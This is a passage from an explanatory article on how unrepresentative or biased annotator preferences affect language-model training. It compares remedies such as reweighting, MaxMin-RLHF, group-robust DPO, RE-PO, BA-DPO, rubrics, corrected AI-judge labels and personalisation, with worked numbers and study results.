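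The same swap changed the public ranking of models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which is the difference between winning 50% and about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A language model asked to explain the votes gives more flattering reasons. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct preferences, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. The most common categories were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). When 50 people saw the same kind of votes with a list of possible reasons, they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. These people were also guessing at someone else's motives, so their agreement shows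 only that the reasons are plausible. Movva and colleagues report that an earlier method based on prompting a language model missed the votes against refusals.

### What each remedy requires

The remedy for a problem found in an audit depends on what the developer knows about the annotators and which assumption is easiest to defend.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
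| Broader recruitment | Money and access to the missing groups | New recruits resemble the users they stand for |
| Reweighting | Annotators' groups and the users' proportions | The few members of a scarce group are typical of it |
| Keeping disagreement | Several ratings per item | Disagreement is more than carelessness |
| Training for the worst-off group | Group labels, or enough choices per person to infer groups | Helping that group justifies a cost to others |
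| Weighting annotators by reliability | Annotator IDs | Each pair has one correct answer |
| Separating out a named bias | A feature that software can detect | Someone can say how common it should be |
| Rubrics | People qualified to write criteria | The criteria are better than the votes they override |
| Correcting an AI judge | Human labels on a sample | The people who label the sample represent the users |
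| Personalisation | Feedback from each user | What users choose is good for them |

Of these methods, only recruiting a broader range of annotators adds missing opinions to the shared dataset. This is usually slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to reweight the labels they already have.

### A reweighting example

Suppose 200 annotators each choose between the two headache answers, where A gives the warning signs and B gives comfort. The developer knows the ages of the annotators and of the assistant's users. Each annotator's weight is their age group's share of users divided by its share of annotators:

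| Age | Share of users | Annotators | Chose A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 140 | 56 (40%) | 0.43 |
| 35 to 64 | 40% | 56 | 28 (50%) | 1.43 |
| 65 and over | 30% | 4 | 3 (75%) | 15 |

Without weights, 43.5% of the annotators choose A. With weights, the figure is 0.3 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 75% = 54.5%, so the majority moves from B to A.

This result depends on very few people. If one of the three older annotators who chose A had chosen B instead, the weighted figure would be 47% and B would win again. Training would exaggerate the effect of that one choice on the answers everyone gets. At a beta of 0.1, with a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal model gives A 86% of the time with the original choices and 23% of the time with the changed one.

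The effective sample size shows how much precision the weights cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{200^2}{1{,}040} \approx 38$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of annotator $i$. With these weights, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 38 equally weighted labels would, so the margin of error rises from about 7 percentage points to about 16.

A developer could cap the weights, say at 5. This would raise the effective sample size to about 107, but older people, who are 30% of users, would count for only 12.5% of the total, and the estimate would fall to 49.4%. Recruiting 56 more older annotators, for a total of 60, would work much better. Their weight would be only 1.28, and the effective sample size would be 200.

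### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can stop discarding disagreement among annotators before changing the training method. Ali and colleagues found that keeping or averaging ratings worked better than taking a majority vote. But ordinary preference training still gives each answer one score, and small groups can have almost no influence on that score.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences to measure how the groups' relative sizes affect a single reward model's accuracy. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

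MaxMin-RLHF starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The language model is then trained to raise the score of whichever group is worst off at the time. The developer doesn't need to know the annotators' backgrounds, but has to choose the number of groups in advance.

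In one test, the resulting model beat its starting point in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one pool scored 55% and 45%. Balancing the pool raised the second group's figure to 52%, so better recruitment alone could have produced about half of this minority's gain. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 prompts.

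The method works best when the groups' wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the model learned to write short, positive reviews. An answer about headaches can likewise be warm and still mention painkillers. But an assistant can't recommend both CT first and MRI first for the same stroke patient. If each group gains equally from its preferred scan, the worst-off group does best when the model recommends each scan half the time, even if one group has 99% of the users.

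Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of that name.) It minimises the loss of the group that the model currently fits worst:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

$D_g$ is the set of preference pairs from group $g$, and $\pi$ is the language model. During training, the algorithm keeps increasing the weight of groups with high losses. Weighting groups by size, by contrast, has no effect when the groups are equally large but one is harder to learn.

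They tested a version based on IPO on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved the results for the worst-fitting country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in that order, Egypt and Japan fitted worst at the start. Both had more data than India or China, so weighting countries inversely by the size of their data would have given Egypt and Japan less influence than India or China.

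This method requires group labels and adds the user's group to the prompt, so the finished assistant needs that label or an estimate of it. Ramesh and colleagues warn that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance. They see no significant advantage to the method when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

### Estimating who is unreliable or biased

Another approach is to model the annotators themselves. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability $\eta$ for each annotator, meaning the chance that one of their labels is correct. Suppose the model being trained currently gives a probability $p$ that the chosen answer is really the better one. The method then calculates how far to trust the label:

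$$w = \frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

Training uses the label as it stands when $w$ is 1 and its opposite when $w$ is 0. An annotator's reliability is the average $w$ of their labels, and the calculation repeats as the model learns. Suppose the model gives an annotator's choice only a 20% chance of being right. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, $w$ is 0.69 and the label still counts in favour of their choice. If their reliability is 0.6, $w$ is 0.27 and the label counts against their choice.

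Cao and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with this method. In a separate test on a Mistral model, the win rate depended heavily on the starting value for reliability. It was 35.5% when that value was 0.9 but about 31% at 0.75 or 0.99, compared with 28.5% for ordinary DPO.

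RE-PO assumes that every pair has one correct label and that other labels are errors. The assumption is reasonable for a missed drug interaction but not for a question of taste or value. If 73 annotators choose the soothing headache answer and 27 nurses consistently choose the one with warnings, the method will tend to rate the nurses as unreliable and may reverse their labels. A developer should check who received low ratings before using the ratings.

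Ferrara and colleagues deal with the opposite problem, a bias that most annotators share. Their method, BA-DPO, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for a feature that the developer names in advance:

$$P_k(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') + \theta_k[\delta(y) - \delta(y')]\big)$$

Here $r$ is an answer's quality, $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is how much annotator $k$ favours the feature. If annotators choose the answer with the feature 73% of the time, a $\theta$ of 1 can explain this even if the two answers are equal in quality. The language model learns only from the part of the annotators' preferences that $\theta$ doesn't explain.

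On the dataset with 60 simulated annotators and coded names, this removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. A single $\theta$ for the whole pool worked about as well as one for each person, so the developer doesn't need annotator IDs. A method that trains for the worst-off group removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because groups that share a bias don't disagree about it. When the researchers sorted annotators into types from their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, the method put at least 54 of the 60 into one type, even though the researchers had planted three.

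On preferences from MultiPref's real annotators, DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. A method that penalises length directly overcorrected, teaching the model to favour shorter answers. BA-DPO's main limitation is that it corrects only biases towards features the developer names. By default, it also keeps those features as common as they were in the reference model, even if that model was already biased.

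### Rubrics and corrected AI labels

A rubric can override annotators' preferences, so an answer about headaches that omits the required warning signs fails no matter how many annotators liked it. This is a sensible remedy when qualified people agree on what an answer must contain. It also moves the risk from the annotators to the rubric, which a language model may help write, as one did for ClinAlign.

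AI judges can label far more pairs than people can, and a small sample of human labels can help correct their errors. Xia and colleagues tested their correction method by reversing 40% of the labels in a dataset and restoring the original labels for a random 20% of the pairs. On a task that asked for positive film reviews, the model trained with the correction beat the starting model 93.3% of the time. Training on the same mixture without the correction gave 83.9%, and training on all the original labels gave 96.1%.

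The correction therefore recovered most of the loss with a fifth of the original labels. But the "human" labels in this task came from GPT-4o-mini, and the errors were random. Random errors, like those of careless raters, weaken a majority without reversing it. A real AI judge's errors tend to lean in one direction, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles them.

Xia and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much quality the model can lose. Part of that limit comes from the limited number of human labels, and it shrinks as the judge agrees with people more often. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, using the judge reduces this part as much as collecting ten times as many human labels would without it. The correction is harder if the human-labelled answers came from a different model, because the developer must estimate how likely each answer was under both models.

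### Who benefits from personalisation

Personalisation adapts the model to each user, so developers don't have to choose one compromise for everyone. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only low-risk preferences. In Community Alignment, people disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1% on a standard measure. The gain is small, but the developer knows what the system has adapted to. A system that adapts to every preference might predict choices better, but it might also learn to tell people what they want to hear about politics or their health.

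Personalisation also seems to work worst for people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings, using 46 English datasets on subjects such as politeness and hate speech. The algorithms were more accurate for annotators who tended to agree with others.

The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range. This error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others. On a 100-point scale, that adds 250 to the average squared difference. If predictions are typically off by 20 points for an annotator with average disagreement, they would be off by about 25 for one whose disagreement is one standard deviation higher. Predictions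 were not significantly better for annotators who had supplied more ratings.

Personalisation may therefore fail the same people a shared model already serves badly, and asking them for more feedback may not help. However, Lowmanstone and colleagues measured disagreement, which can come from carelessness as well as from an uncommon view. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their answers. Repeating items would help separate careless annotators from those with uncommon views. The study is also correlational, and it covers ratings of single texts, so the pattern may differ for preference pairs.

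### Someone has to decide what counts as bias

All of these methods depend on a judgement that can't be derived from the labels. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this about BA-DPO, where the developer chooses both the feature and how common it should be. Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing all of the annotators' preference for length would also remove some of their judgement about quality.

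Some preferences in the Chatbot Arena votes are harder to judge than others. Few people would defend training a model to help with serious crimes because voters liked the answers. But voters also favoured answers that included sexual roleplay over answers that avoided it, by 14 percentage points. Movva and colleagues class this preference as potentially unsafe. Some developers would call it a legitimate taste among adults, and others would exclude it for reasons unrelated to safety. If the voters are supposed to represent the public, in Coyne's sense, reversing their votes also takes away the authority the developer gave them.

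Correction can still be legitimate despite this objection, because leaving the labels alone is also a decision. It lets whoever joined the annotator pool determine how often the model refuses, flatters or writes long answers. But the developer should record who made each correction and why, and keep the original labels so that others can reverse it. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people affected by the choice. They also advise treating estimates of individual annotators' biases as personal data, since a company could use them to dismiss annotators for their views.

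### AI judges grade many of the repairs

Many of the reported improvements depend on AI judges, which have their own preferences. In the larger MaxMin-RLHF experiments, GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the method satisfied the preferences GPT-4 attributed to two groups of people. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries and dialogues in their tests.

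BA-DPO's results show how a reward model can mislead when its own scores depend on length. Ferrara and colleagues used one to check whether removing the length bias had made answers worse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores followed answer length almost exactly, from 4.9 for the shortest answers to 6.7 for the longest. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and ordinary DPO 6.5, but this difference may only reflect the length that BA-DPO had removed. The researchers therefore relied on a different check, comparing how well the trained model predicted annotators' choices when two answers differed greatly in length and when they didn't. Ordinary DPO did better when the lengths differed greatly, a sign that it had learned to use length. BA-DPO largely closed this gap in the smaller model and roughly halved it in the larger one.

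Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a second AI judge and found similar gains. This makes it less likely that the gains come from a quirk of one judge, but both judges may be biased toward the same kind of answer. The tests by Ramesh and colleagues and by Lowmanstone and colleagues avoid this problem because they use survey data and ratings that the algorithm hasn't seen. But these tests measure how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether people are better off with the assistant. None of the main results for MaxMin-RLHF, RE-PO, BA-DPO or corrected AI feedback comes from people judging the finished model's answers, so a developer who adopts one of these methods still has to run that test.
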